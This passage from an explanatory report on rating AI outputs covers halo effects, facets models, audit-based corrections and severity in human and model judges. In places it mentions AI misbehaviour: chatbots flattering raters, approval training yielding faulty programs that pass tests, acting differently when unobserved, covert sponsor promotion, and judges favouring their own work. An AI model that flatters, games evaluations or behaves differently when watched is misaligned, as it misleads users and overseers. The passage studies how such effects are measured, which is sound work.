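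Planted material can also reveal halo. *Beyond reliability* tested raters of simulated performances on one good, one mediocre and one poor performance. It counted how many raters put the three in the right order, which is an easy test because a rater who guesses will pass one time in six. It also used the spread of each rater's scores to look for people who missed bad behaviour in a good performance or good behaviour in a poor one. A company could test for this more directly by putting a wrong dose into an otherwise excellent reply and a correct dose into a rude one. If a physician's accuracy scores follow the manners rather than the dose, her ratings show halo, and the company can tell this without knowing how closely manners and accuracy are really correlated.

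Errors that an editor plants in a chatbot's answers may be easier to catch than the chatbot's own. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training on approval produced faulty programs that passed every test some evaluators wrote. An editor who swaps one number for another is unlikely to create errors that are as hard to detect. The company can instead collect answers in which fact-checkers have found real errors, and add the compliments to those. It should also mix them with many ordinary answers, because physicians who notice that half the answers are wrong will read more suspiciously than usual.

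A developer can also plant some kinds of dishonesty, for example by secretly instructing a chatbot to promote a sponsor's drug, and see whether experts still rate it as honest. Nobody knows the correct score for warmth or maturity, so for those traits a company has to use the counterfactual test. That test can show that a feature influences the raters, but not which of the two ratings was right.

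### Giving each trait its own rater

If a different officer had rated each quality in Thorndike's study, no single officer's general view of a man could have linked the ratings.

In *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*, Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012) compared two ways of scoring 2,000 essays by seventh-grade students. Four groups of 40 trained raters each scored one trait (the development of ideas, organisation, voice, or the conventions of writing), and another 40 raters scored all four. The scores for different traits correlated at 0.54 on average when separate raters scored them, and at 0.67 when the same raters scored everything. The essays were the same in both cases, so a closer relationship between the traits themselves can't explain the higher correlation.

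The raters who scored everything also agreed less with one another. On each trait, the scores of two such raters correlated at between 0.39 and 0.49, compared with 0.47 to 0.55 for raters who scored only that trait. One would expect both results if each rater forms a personal impression of an essay. That impression would make the rater's four scores more alike, and because other raters form different impressions, it would also make raters agree less with one another.

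Lai and colleagues fitted a model that divided the scores into a part for each trait and a part for each way of scoring. The separate raters each scored only one trait, so their scores should have had little of the second kind. They had a good deal, and it correlated at 0.91 with the corresponding part for the raters who scored every trait. The researchers call this "somewhat odd". One possible explanation is that something in the essays, such as fluent sentences, influenced all the raters whichever trait they were scoring. Another is that good writers tend to be good at everything, and the model attributed some of this true halo to the scoring method.

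If the first explanation is right, a confident tone could raise both the accuracy scores one physician gives an AI's answers and the honesty scores another physician gives them. The two sets of scores would then correlate even though the physicians had never met. Using separate raters prevents one person's overall impression from affecting every score, but it doesn't prevent a feature of the answers from influencing each rater directly.

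Lai and colleagues didn't assign raters to groups at random. In one of the single-trait groups, 85% were under 60, compared with 40% in the group that scored every trait. The groups did about equally well in the qualifying tests, so age probably doesn't explain the result, but a company repeating the design should randomise. It would also need several times as many experts, which is expensive when they are physicians. Model judges, like Sunkavalli's, are cheaper to separate by trait.

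Changing the order of the criteria on the form is another easy test. In *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect in L2 writing* (Kim, 2020), 11 newly trained raters scored 30 essays by second-language writers for content, organisation, vocabulary and language use. Halo across the group was about the same whether the criteria appeared in that order or in reverse, but it was lower when the order was random. The essays were the same each time, so some of the halo under the fixed orders was probably illusory, unless the random order made the raters less consistent.

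### The multitrait-multimethod table

A second physician using the same form is a weak check on the first, because anything that sways one may sway the other. Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued more generally, in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, that agreement between two very similar ways of measuring a trait shows reliability, while agreement between two very different ways shows validity, with many degrees in between. They proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table.

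One of their examples comes from a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, in which schoolchildren rated one another's characters and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. These are the figures for two of the traits, with each measure's reliability in brackets:

| | Courtesy, rated by peers | Honesty, rated by peers | Courtesy, from the test | Honesty, from the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
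| Courtesy, rated by peers | (0.82) | | | |
| Honesty, rated by peers | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| Courtesy, from the test | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| Honesty, from the test | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

The 0.12 in the bottom row is the correlation between a child's honesty as rated by other children and the same child's honesty according to the test. If both methods measured honesty, the correlation should be much higher.

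The 0.14 just above it is the correlation between the peers' ratings of honesty and the test's score for courtesy. The peers' honesty ratings therefore correlated slightly more with the test's courtesy score than with its honesty score. The difference of 0.02 means nothing in itself, but the correlation between the two measures of honesty should have been clearly higher.

The 0.74 is the correlation between the peers' ratings of courtesy and their ratings of honesty. It is far above 0.12, so having the same raters mattered much more than rating the same trait. It is also close to 0.80, the reliability of the honesty ratings. The children's ratings of a classmate's courtesy therefore predicted their ratings of that classmate's honesty almost as well as a second round of honesty ratings would have.

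Those comparisons are three of Campbell and Fiske's four requirements. Two methods' scores for the same trait should correlate. That correlation should be higher than the correlation between one method's scores for that trait and the other method's scores for a different trait, and higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method. The fourth requirement is that the traits should correlate with one another in the same pattern whichever method is used, which takes at least three traits to check.

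Courtesy and honesty fail all three of the requirements that can be checked here, but the table doesn't show which method is at fault. The word-association test was unreliable, but with these reliabilities the two measures of honesty could still have correlated at up to $\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.38}$, or about 0.55. If the test measured neither trait and courteous children really were more honest, the peers' ratings could have been quite good. To show that the raters were at fault, you need a second method that you already have some reason to trust.

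Such a method might test a chatbot's honesty by recording whether it admits a planted mistake, or whether it gives the same account of its actions when it believes nobody is checking. For accuracy, a fact-checker could look up each claim. If physicians' honesty ratings followed the fact-checker's results more closely than the results of the honesty tests, the ratings would be measuring accuracy rather than honesty. A physician's written comments wouldn't count as a separate method, since whatever influenced her scores would have influenced her comments too. A model judge that learned from human preferences is only somewhat better as a separate method.

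When two methods share an influence, all the correlations between them rise, including those for the same trait. Campbell and Fiske therefore advise looking at how far the same-trait correlations exceed the rest. In Lai and colleagues' data, scores from the two kinds of raters correlated at an average of 0.64 for the same trait and at 0.52 for different traits. Only the gap of 0.12 is evidence that the raters could tell one trait from another.

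A company with two physicians and two traits can make a rough version of this table from the scores it already has by treating each physician as a method. It should check whether the first physician's accuracy scores correlate more with the second physician's accuracy scores than with her own honesty scores. According to Campbell and Fiske, the ratings in Chi's very large 1937 study of halo generally failed that test.

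### A statistical model of halo raters

Psychometricians have also tried to identify halo from the scores alone, usually with a *facets model*. It describes a score as the result of several things at once: how good the answer is, how demanding the criterion is, and how strict the rater is. If $P_c$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives answer $n$ a score of $c$ on criterion $i$, then

$$\ln\frac{P_c}{P_{c-1}} = \theta_n - (\beta_i + \tau_{ic}) - \lambda_j$$

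The left side is the log odds of a score over the score just below it, for example a 4 over a 3. On the right, $\theta_n$ is the quality of the answer, and $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of the criterion, since completeness, for example, may be harder to score well on than clarity. The threshold $\tau_{ic}$ allows some steps on the scale to be harder than others, and $\lambda_j$ is the rater's severity.

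Jin and Chiu (2022), in *A mixture Rasch facets model for rater's illusory halo effects*, added a second kind of rater. "Mixture" means that the model assumes a mixture of two groups, and Rasch was the Danish mathematician whose work it builds on. Each rater has a switch, $x_j$, which is 0 for a normal rater and 1 for a halo rater:

$$\ln\frac{P_c}{P_{c-1}} = \theta_n - (1-x_j)(\beta_i + \tau_{ic}) - x_j(\beta^* + \tau^*_c) - \lambda_j$$

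When $x_j$ is 0, the starred terms drop out, leaving the ordinary facets model. When $x_j$ is 1, the terms that depend on the criterion drop out, so the halo rater applies one general standard, with difficulty $\beta^*$ and thresholds $\tau^*_c$, to every criterion on the form.

For example, suppose that physicians can only pass or fail an answer on each criterion. The answer has a quality of 1, clarity has a difficulty of −1, completeness has a difficulty of 1, and the general standard and all other terms are 0. A normal rater's log-odds of passing the answer are 2 for clarity and 0 for completeness, so she passes it 88% of the time on clarity and 50% of the time on completeness. A halo rater's log-odds are 1 for both, so she passes it 73% of the time on each. The difference becomes obvious over many answers. If clarity and completeness were equally difficult, the two physicians would behave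 identically and the model could not distinguish them.

Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, report that the model put over 99% of raters in the right group in Jin and Chiu's simulation. The test conditions were ideal, because every simulated rater was either entirely normal or entirely a halo rater, as the model assumes. Eckes and Jin then tried the model on real essays from a German language exam for international students. The raters were trained specialists in German as a foreign language. Eighteen scored 307 people's essays on three criteria, and twelve scored 206 people's essays on nine.

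The halo model did not fit either set of scores better than the ordinary facets model. In the set with three criteria, only one rater looked like a possible halo rater, and the estimated $x_j$ of 0.74 was too uncertain to support a conclusion. In the set with nine criteria, three of the twelve raters appeared to be halo raters, with estimates between 0.95 and 1.00. Two others had estimates of about 0.6 that were too uncertain to use. Still, switching to the halo model moved essays in this set by less than one place in the ranking on average.

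So either these raters had little halo or the model had too little information to detect it. Eckes and Jin think the second is possible, because most raters had scored only about 30 essays and many of the criteria were about equally difficult. They suggest examining the three flagged raters' scoring closely, which seems right. A flag is a good reason to give a rater a test with planted errors, but it isn't a strong enough reason to dismiss her.

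The model's definition of halo is also narrow, covering only raters who ignore the differences between criteria. Suppose a physician likes chatbot B and adds a point to all its scores, while still scoring completeness lower than clarity. Her scores keep the normal pattern, so the model would probably class her as normal. Yet this is the kind of halo that leads a company to choose the wrong chatbot. The model also gives each answer a single quality, $\theta_n$, for all the criteria, which may suit essays in German. It doesn't suit a chatbot that is accurate but cold.

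Older methods are even harder to interpret. Analysts used to look for halo in a rater's *fit statistic*, which compares how far her scores stray from the facets model's predictions with how far they are expected to stray. Its expected value is 1. Kim points out that when a rater gives the same score on every criterion, the statistic falls below 1 if the criteria are about equally difficult, because her scores are too predictable. It rises above 1 if the criteria differ a lot in difficulty, because the model then expects her scores to vary. An analyst therefore has to know how much the criteria differ to tell whether a high or a low value suggests halo.

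### Why a shared bias escapes the model

None of these statistics can find a bias that all the raters share. Suppose that every physician likes a confident tone, and that the tone of answer $n$ is worth $b_n$ to all of them. The ordinary facets model becomes

$$\ln\frac{P_c}{P_{c-1}} = (\theta_n + b_n) - (\beta_i + \tau_{ic}) - \lambda_j$$

The two terms in the first bracket always appear together. Each rater will therefore give the same score to a hesitant answer with a quality of 2 and a confident answer with a quality of 1 and a bonus of 1. The model estimates a quality of 2 for both. As with the 40/40/20 panel, adding raters won't correct this error.

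Something similar happens if all the raters ignore the differences between criteria. The difficulties $\beta_i$ then come out nearly equal, and nobody stands out as a halo rater because there are no normal raters to compare them with. The scores would look the same if the criteria really were equally difficult. Kim's experiment offers a way to distinguish the two cases, since criteria that really are equally difficult should stay that way when the form presents them in random order.

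In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues present the facets model as an answer to the weaknesses of agreement statistics and use it on safety ratings of AI conversations. The model reveals differences in severity and misuse of the rating scale, which agreement statistics can hide. But it can't fix one of the weaknesses they list, which is that consistent raters can share systematic biases.

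### When expert-rated ideas meet the laboratory

Outcomes can expose a bias that all raters share, if the outcomes don't depend on the same impressions. Experts had judged a language model's research ideas to be more novel than human researchers' ideas, and had expected them to work better. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas. They gave each researcher one idea at random, without revealing its source, and asked for working code and a four-page paper. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each. Other experts, who also didn't know the source, then reviewed the results and scored them out of 10.

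| | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every scale and finished slightly behind the human ideas, although with only 43 projects those final differences could be due to chance. The overall score fell by 1.98 points for the AI ideas and 0.63 for the human ones, and this difference is less likely to be due to chance. Reviewers may be harder on finished papers than on proposals, but that should have affected both groups, so the human ideas serve as a control and the extra fall of 1.35 points is specific to the AI ideas.

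Some of the overrating came from missing information rather than contamination. Several reviewers of the proposals said their scores assumed the experiments would succeed, since they could not yet know the results. But missing information alone should have led them to overrate both kinds of idea about equally. They overrated the AI proposals more, so something about those proposals raised their scores without leading to better research.

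Si and colleagues identified one such feature. The AI proposals often included studies with native speakers or other human experts, and one reviewer said that such a study could be a major contribution. A language model can propose one without having to run it, and in six projects the researchers carrying out the ideas replaced it with automatic scoring. This explains only a small part of the gap, though, because leaving those six projects out didn't change the conclusions. The researchers who carried out AI ideas also worked about 19 hours less on average than those who carried out human ideas. Reviewers rated code quality equally in both groups, which suggests that the difference in effort didn't matter much.

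The ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and all concerned ways of prompting language models. The study is therefore of little use for judging the quality of ideas from today's models, but it is more informative about the reviewers. Their scores for the proposals were mostly only weakly correlated with the scores for the finished projects, and for excitement scores among AI ideas, the correlation was moderately negative.

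The outcome in this study was itself a set of expert ratings. The later reviewers saw experimental results, so their scores are better evidence about effectiveness, but a well-written paper could still have influenced them, and would be less likely to influence a measure such as task completion time.

### Developers' estimates against the clock

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, compared programmers' opinions of AI tools with the time their work took. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced developers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A virtual coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task.

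The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they estimated that AI had cut it by 20%. Tasks with AI actually took 19% longer. Specialists in economics and machine learning, who only read about the experiment, predicted reductions of 39% and 38% respectively.

These developers were experts on their own projects and had just spent many hours with the tools. They had recorded the time for each task themselves, so they knew how long they had worked, but they misjudged how that compared with working without AI. No developer can observe that comparison directly, because nobody can do the same task for the first time both with and without AI. The experiment measured the size of their error but not its cause, which may be that working with AI felt easier and they mistook ease for speed.

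The result is also out of date as a guide to AI tools. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 and reported in a February update that AI now seemed to save time (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither estimate is clearly different from no effect.

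METR considers even these estimates unreliable and probably too low because developers avoided working without AI. Many refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without it, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

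Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the other 60. The true saving is 20%. If she excludes from the experiment 30 of the 40 tasks on which AI helps, the remaining 70 tasks will show a saving of about 7%.

So the developers' opinion of AI, which the experiment was supposed to check, influenced which tasks it measured. This may also have happened to some extent in the original trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. A hospital that compared two chatbots by patient outcomes would have the same problem if its doctors took their hardest cases to the chatbot they preferred.

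METR is considering giving every developer the same fixed tasks. This would stop developers from holding tasks back, but the tasks would be less like their real work. METR could also randomly assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none, but that would make it even harder to recruit people who dislike working without AI.

Meanwhile, people's estimates have grown. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI affected their work. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. Both answers could be right, because AI makes it quick to do things that weren't worth doing before. Measured speed is therefore the wrong outcome for checking estimates of value.

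The survey has no measured outcome to compare with these estimates, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR examined the seven people who had reported a gain in value of ten times or more on at least two questions. It found public work by only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. Their knowledge of the earlier experiment may have made their estimates more accurate, or it may have made them too cautious. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

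## Correcting ratings and replacing raters

A company that finds its physicians' ratings are contaminated can adjust them for differences between physicians, correct them with reference answers, or try to remove the effect of length and style. It can also replace the physicians with model judges.

### Adjusting for severity

Psychometricians mostly use the facets model, whose full name is the many-facet Rasch model, to adjust scores for severity. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied it to ratings of AI output in this form:

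$$\ln\frac{P_c}{P_{c-1}} = \theta_n - \beta_i - \lambda_j - \tau_{jc}$$

As before, $\theta_n$ is the quality of the answer, $\beta_i$ the difficulty of the criterion and $\lambda_j$ the severity of the rater. The threshold $\tau_{jc}$ now depends on the rater instead of the criterion, so the model can be used to distinguish a physician who scores everything low from one who rarely gives a 1 or a 5, a habit called centrality.

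Suppose an answer has a quality of 1.5, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.5 and all the thresholds are 0. For a lenient physician with a severity of −0.5, the log odds of giving a 4 instead of a 3 are 1.5, so when she gives one of those two scores, she gives the 4 about 82% of the time. For a strict physician with a severity of 1, the log odds are 0 and the share is 50%.

Adjusting for rater severity matters most when raters see different material. Suppose a strict physician rates most of version A's answers and averages 3.4, while a lenient one rates most of version B's and averages 3.9. If both also rated the same 40 answers, and the strict physician scored those 0.5 points lower on average, the difference in severity would explain B's whole lead. Without overlap, nobody could tell a strict physician from one who was given worse answers.

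Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used OpenAI's published data on summaries of news articles. Fifteen trained raters had given 6,312 ratings, scoring summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models trained in different ways, human writers, and a rule that copied the first three sentences of the article. In the raw averages, T5 scored highest among the language models. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the human writers. One of them had ranked third among the language models in the raw averages, partly because a severe rater who avoided extreme scores had rated many of its summaries.

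This shows how much an adjustment can change a ranking, but not that the new ranking is right. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the analysis a proof of concept. They tried to include the source of the summary in the model but could not estimate that version, so they fitted a separate model for each source. Unless those models are linked, a quality score of 1 for one source may not mean the same as a 1 for another. The raters' severity also varied by source. A company should worry about a rater who is strict with one system and lenient with another, and a single severity estimate for that rater would hide the difference.

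Sunkavalli ranked 12 model judges by how well their essay scores agreed with human scores, then tested whether adjusting for severity changed the ranking more than chance would. The adjustment made 16 pairs of judges swap places, but the largest swap involved a change of 0.029 in agreement, and chance alone could easily have produced changes of up to 0.107. A company should run a similar test before it drops a chatbot because of an adjusted ranking.

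Severity adjustment also can't show which raters have the right standard. In *Bias and Reliability in AI Safety Assessment*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues (2025) fitted a facets model to 36,400 safety ratings of AI-generated conversations. The detection rate was 39.1% among Asian raters and 28.7% among White raters. An adjustment would bring the two groups to a common level, but the first group may have been raising false alarms or the second may have been missing real dangers.

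Niu and colleagues also ran simulations in which diverse teams of 8 to 10 people reached a reliability of at least 70%, compared with 62% for smaller, homogeneous teams. Team size alone could explain the difference. For example, if the smaller teams had five members, enlarging them to nine would raise their reliability from 62% to about 75% with no change in diversity.

### Why the flattering version still wins

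Suppose that version A's answers truly deserve an average of 3.5 and version B's deserve 3.2, but B's flattery adds 0.6 points with every physician. Three physicians who differ in severity rate both versions:

| | Strict physician | Average physician | Lenient physician | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, raw | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| B, raw | 3.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| A, adjusted for severity | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
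| B, adjusted for severity | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

The adjustment removes every difference between the physicians, as intended, but B, the worse version, still leads by 0.3 points. Because the physicians now agree completely that B is better, the company is more confident in the wrong conclusion than before.

A facets model can't find a bias that all the raters share, because the ratings would have been the same if B really deserved 3.8. Jiao, Song and Lee (2025) point out in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* that the model also can't show that a whole panel is too generous, because it scales the raters' severities to average 0.

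Suppose flattery affected only half of a large panel of physicians, adding 1.2 points to their ratings of B. The average effect would still be 0.6, but the physicians would agree about A and disagree about B. An analyst could detect this by adding a term for each combination of physician and version. The company would learn that something about B divides its panel, but it would still need outside evidence to find out which half was right.

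### Subtracting the average gap

Reference answers supply that evidence. The company takes a random sample of each version's answers and has specialists check every claim against medical guidelines, working from a list of claims that somebody else has copied out without the compliments. A fixed rule turns the results into a score from 1 to 5. For each audited answer, the company subtracts this reference score from the physicians' rating, and it then subtracts the average gap from the version's overall mean:

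$$\text{corrected mean} = \text{mean of all ratings} - \text{average of (rating} - \text{reference) in the audit}$$

| | Mean rating | Average gap in the audit | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 3.5 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Version B | 3.8 | 0.6 | 3.2 |

On average, this recovers the true scores. Nobody needs to know that flattery was the cause, and the method would work equally well if the 0.6 points had come from confident prose or a famous name. The specialists don't need to get the absolute level right either. If they are half a point too strict with both versions, the error cancels when the company compares them.

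In any one audit, however, the average gap will be partly a matter of luck. Suppose the company audits 100 answers from each version and the gaps have a standard deviation of 1.0. Each average gap then has a standard error of $1.0/\sqrt{100} = 0.10$. The difference between the two versions depends on both gaps, so its standard error from the audit alone is

$$\sqrt{0.10^2 + 0.10^2} \approx 0.14$$

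The true difference is 0.3, or just over two standard errors. The audit will put A ahead about 98% of the time, but the difference will be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only about 56% of the time. To raise that to 80%, the company would have to audit about 175 answers from each version.

Statisticians call this method *prediction-powered inference*. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for scientists who have a few expensive measurements and many cheap predictions from a machine-learning model. Here the physicians' ratings serve as the predictions. As *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains, poor predictions make the result less precise but don't bias it, because the measured cases show how wrong the predictions are.

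*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of the corrected mean for right-or-wrong labels. One part of the variance shrinks as the company collects more ratings, and the other shrinks only as it audits more answers. The same division applies to graded scores. If the physicians rate 2,000 further answers from each version, with a standard deviation of 1.0, the standard error of the difference is 0.145. Rating 20,000 from each would lower it only to 0.142. A company that has already collected thousands of ratings should therefore spend its remaining money on the audit. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for calculating the audit size needed.

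The company can also save money by auditing both versions' answers to the same questions, because a question that leads physicians to overrate A may lead them to overrate B too. If the gaps correlate at 0.5, the standard error from the audit falls from 0.14 to 0.10.

Sometimes the physicians' ratings aren't worth using. If the reference scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, comparing the 200 reference scores directly, without the ratings, gives a standard error of about 0.17, which is worse than the corrected ratings achieve. If the standard deviation is only 0.8, the direct comparison gives 0.11, which is better than the corrected ratings. A tuned version of the method avoids this problem by giving the ratings less weight when they follow the reference scores poorly.

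The audited answers have to be a fair sample. If the company audits only answers that patients complained about, it will overestimate the average gap. It can still audit some kinds of answer more heavily than others, provided it chooses at random and knows each answer's chance of selection. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) describes the standard approach, which weights each audited case by the inverse of that chance. If long answers are twice as likely to enter the audit, each one counts half as much.

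The correction also fixes only the average. Some of B's answers may flatter a lot and others not at all, so subtracting 0.6 from every rating would leave the flattering answers rated too high and the others too low. This doesn't matter to a company choosing between two versions, but it matters a great deal to a developer who trains a model on the individual ratings, because the answers that flatter most would still earn the highest rewards.

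### When the reference answers are contaminated too

Suppose the company cuts costs by having senior physicians rate the original answers, with the compliments left in, and treats their scores as reference answers. B's flattery raises the ordinary physicians' scores by 0.6 points and the senior physicians' scores by 0.4. The average gap between the two groups' scores for B is now only 0.2, so B's corrected mean is 3.6, and B again scores higher than A.

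In general, let $T$ be the true mean, $b$ the bias in the ratings and $c$ the bias in the supposed reference answers. The corrected mean is

$$(T + b) - (b - c) = T + c$$

The senior physicians' bias completely replaces the ordinary physicians' bias. In this example, the company makes the right choice only if flattery adds less than 0.3 points to B's reference scores. Auditing more answers doesn't help, because it only brings the estimate closer to the wrong value.

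A company should put more effort into protecting the reference answers than the ratings. Senior physicians know more medicine, but flattery can still influence them. A junior pharmacist who looks up a list of doses and never sees the compliments may be a better source of reference answers. The company can also test its reference procedure as it would test the physicians, by planting errors in both plain and flattering answers.

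*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* proposes using several imperfect measurements in place of reference answers. This might help a company whose measurements, such as physicians' scores, an automatic fact-checker and patients' later questions, go wrong in different ways. It can't help if flattery raises all the measurements together, since they would then agree on the wrong answer, as the three physicians did.

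### Controlling for length and style

Many leaderboards, which rank language models by how often people or model judges prefer their answers, try to remove the effect of length and style without any reference answers. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, cite one example, a length-controlled version of the AlpacaEval leaderboard that Dubois and colleagues published in 2024. A simple model of this kind predicts which of two answers will win:

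$$\ln\frac{P(\text{B wins})}{P(\text{A wins})} = (\theta_B - \theta_A) + \gamma\,(L_B - L_A)$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of each system, $L$ is the length of its answer in hundreds of words, and $\gamma$ is the advantage from each extra hundred words. Similar terms can account for headings, lists and bold type. The leaderboard then ranks systems by $\theta$ alone, so the ranking reflects how often B would win if its answers were as long as A's.

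Suppose B wins 60% of comparisons, which is a log odds of 0.41. Its answers are 100 words longer than A's, and the model estimates $\gamma$ at 0.30. Subtracting 0.30 leaves a log odds of 0.11, so B would win only about 53% of comparisons at equal length.

Subtracting the effect of length from the ratings is the right correction only if the extra words made the answers no better. Suppose physicians add 0.2 points for every extra 100 words, whatever those words contain, and every extra 100 words also comes with 0.3 points of real quality, because longer answers more often include warnings that a patient needs. A regression on the ratings would show them rising by 0.5 points per 100 words, but it couldn't separate the physicians' bias from the real quality.

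If B's answers are 100 words longer than A's and 0.3 points better, physicians will put B ahead by 0.5. The length control then subtracts 0.5, leaving a tie. The raw ratings exaggerate B's lead by 0.2 points, but the controlled ratings are less accurate because they remove B's entire 0.3-point advantage.

The control can also remove too little. Chatbots may write their longest answers to the hardest questions, where they make more mistakes. If the physicians' true bias is 0.2 points per 100 words but quality falls by 0.1 points over the same length, ratings will rise by only 0.1 points, and the regression will capture only half of the bias.

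The company can get a better estimate from an experiment like the one by Bharadwaj and colleagues, who rewrote answers to add a single feature. It could pad some answers with words that add nothing and measure how much the ratings rise. If they rise by 0.2 points per 100 words, the company should subtract 0.2 instead of 0.5, which gives B its correct lead of 0.3. Bharadwaj and colleagues' results for jargon show why correlations in existing data are a poor substitute for such an experiment.

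Even a correct estimate covers only the features someone thought to count. If a chatbot no longer gets higher ratings for long answers, its developer can still train it to compliment users, and a leaderboard that counts only words and headings won't correct for the flattery.

### Severity and halo in model judges

Replacing the physicians altogether with a model judge would avoid the effect of compliments on a rater's mood and the pressure to please an employer. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a more cautious approach from educational testing, where a scoring program gets no special trust. Its users have to show, as they would for a person, that it agrees with other raters, is not unduly harsh or lenient, and is fair.

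Model judges differ in severity far more than trained people do. Sunkavalli had 12 of them score 977 Portuguese school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest averaged 189 points below. Yet each judge's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, so choosing a judge by correlation would not have revealed the difference in severity. On four sets of English essays, the gap between the strictest and most lenient judges was 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two trained people who scored each set differed by about 1%. Some of that contrast comes from comparing the extremes of 11 judges with only two people, but after Sunkavalli adjusted for this, severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much among the judges as among the people.

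Jiao and colleagues found a similar spread when ten older models and two certified examiners scored 30 students' writing in Chinese. The strictest model, Gemini 2.0, had a severity of 1.25, while the more lenient examiner had a severity of −0.81. The facets model puts the examiner's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores at about eight times Gemini's.

A judge that is equally harsh on both chatbots doesn't distort the comparison, but changing the judge between tests can. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the scores of the same essays fell by 133 points. A proportional drop on a scale from 1 to 5 would be about half a point, more than the true difference between versions A and B.

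Severity can also depend on what the judge is reading. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rate social media comments on ten questions about hate speech. All nine found signs of hatred more readily than the median human rater did, but their severity varied with the group the comment attacked. In 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group, severity differed significantly from the model's usual level. Subtracting a single number from each judge's ratings would not remove any of these differences.

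The order of the questions affected some models' ratings. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed it, the odds that GPT-OSS 120B would choose the more hateful of two neighbouring ratings fell by almost half. The effect was significant only for the four least capable of the nine models, so it may fade as models improve.

Halo appears in model judges too. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) asked GPT-4 to score news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article and two other qualities in a single reply. Its scores for coherence and consistency correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts who rated the same summaries. True halo can't explain the difference, because the summaries were the same. Noise in the experts' ratings, and their tendency to give nearly every summary a high consistency score, may explain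 some of it.

A language model writes its scores one after another, and each score becomes part of the input for the next. In another test by Stureborg and colleagues, GPT-3.5's coherence scores agreed somewhat less with the experts' when coherence was third or fourth on the list than when it was first. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related problem in which a judge's verdict on one criterion changes with the other criteria in the same request, even though the answer being judged stays the same.

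This kind of halo is easier to reduce in models than in people. A developer can send each criterion to a model in a fresh request, so that it scores each one without seeing its earlier scores, whereas a physician remembers the honesty score she has just given. Separate requests halved halo in Sunkavalli's experiment, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses them as its main method to reduce halo. As with separate human raters, a confident tone can still influence the scores.

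### Model judges compared with experts

In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared model judges with specialists in payment risk. Five models each wrote an explanation of why some kinds of business are riskier than others for a payment network. The same models then scored all five explanations out of 10, first with the models' names shown and then with labels such as "Expert 3" instead. Twenty-six specialists scored the explanations on the same criteria without knowing which model had written each one.

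The models' scores were on average 0.46 points higher than the specialists' when the names were visible and 0.43 points higher when they were hidden, so seeing the names accounted for little of the difference.

Some models also favoured their own work. With names visible, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own explanation 0.77 points above the average of the other four judges, and Grok 4 scored its own 0.71 above. Hiding the names reduced these gaps to 0.56 and 0.60. Wang and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from each model's general way of scoring rather than from recognising the author. They may be right, but a model could also recognise its own writing without a label, as frequent users of language models can recognise AI text.

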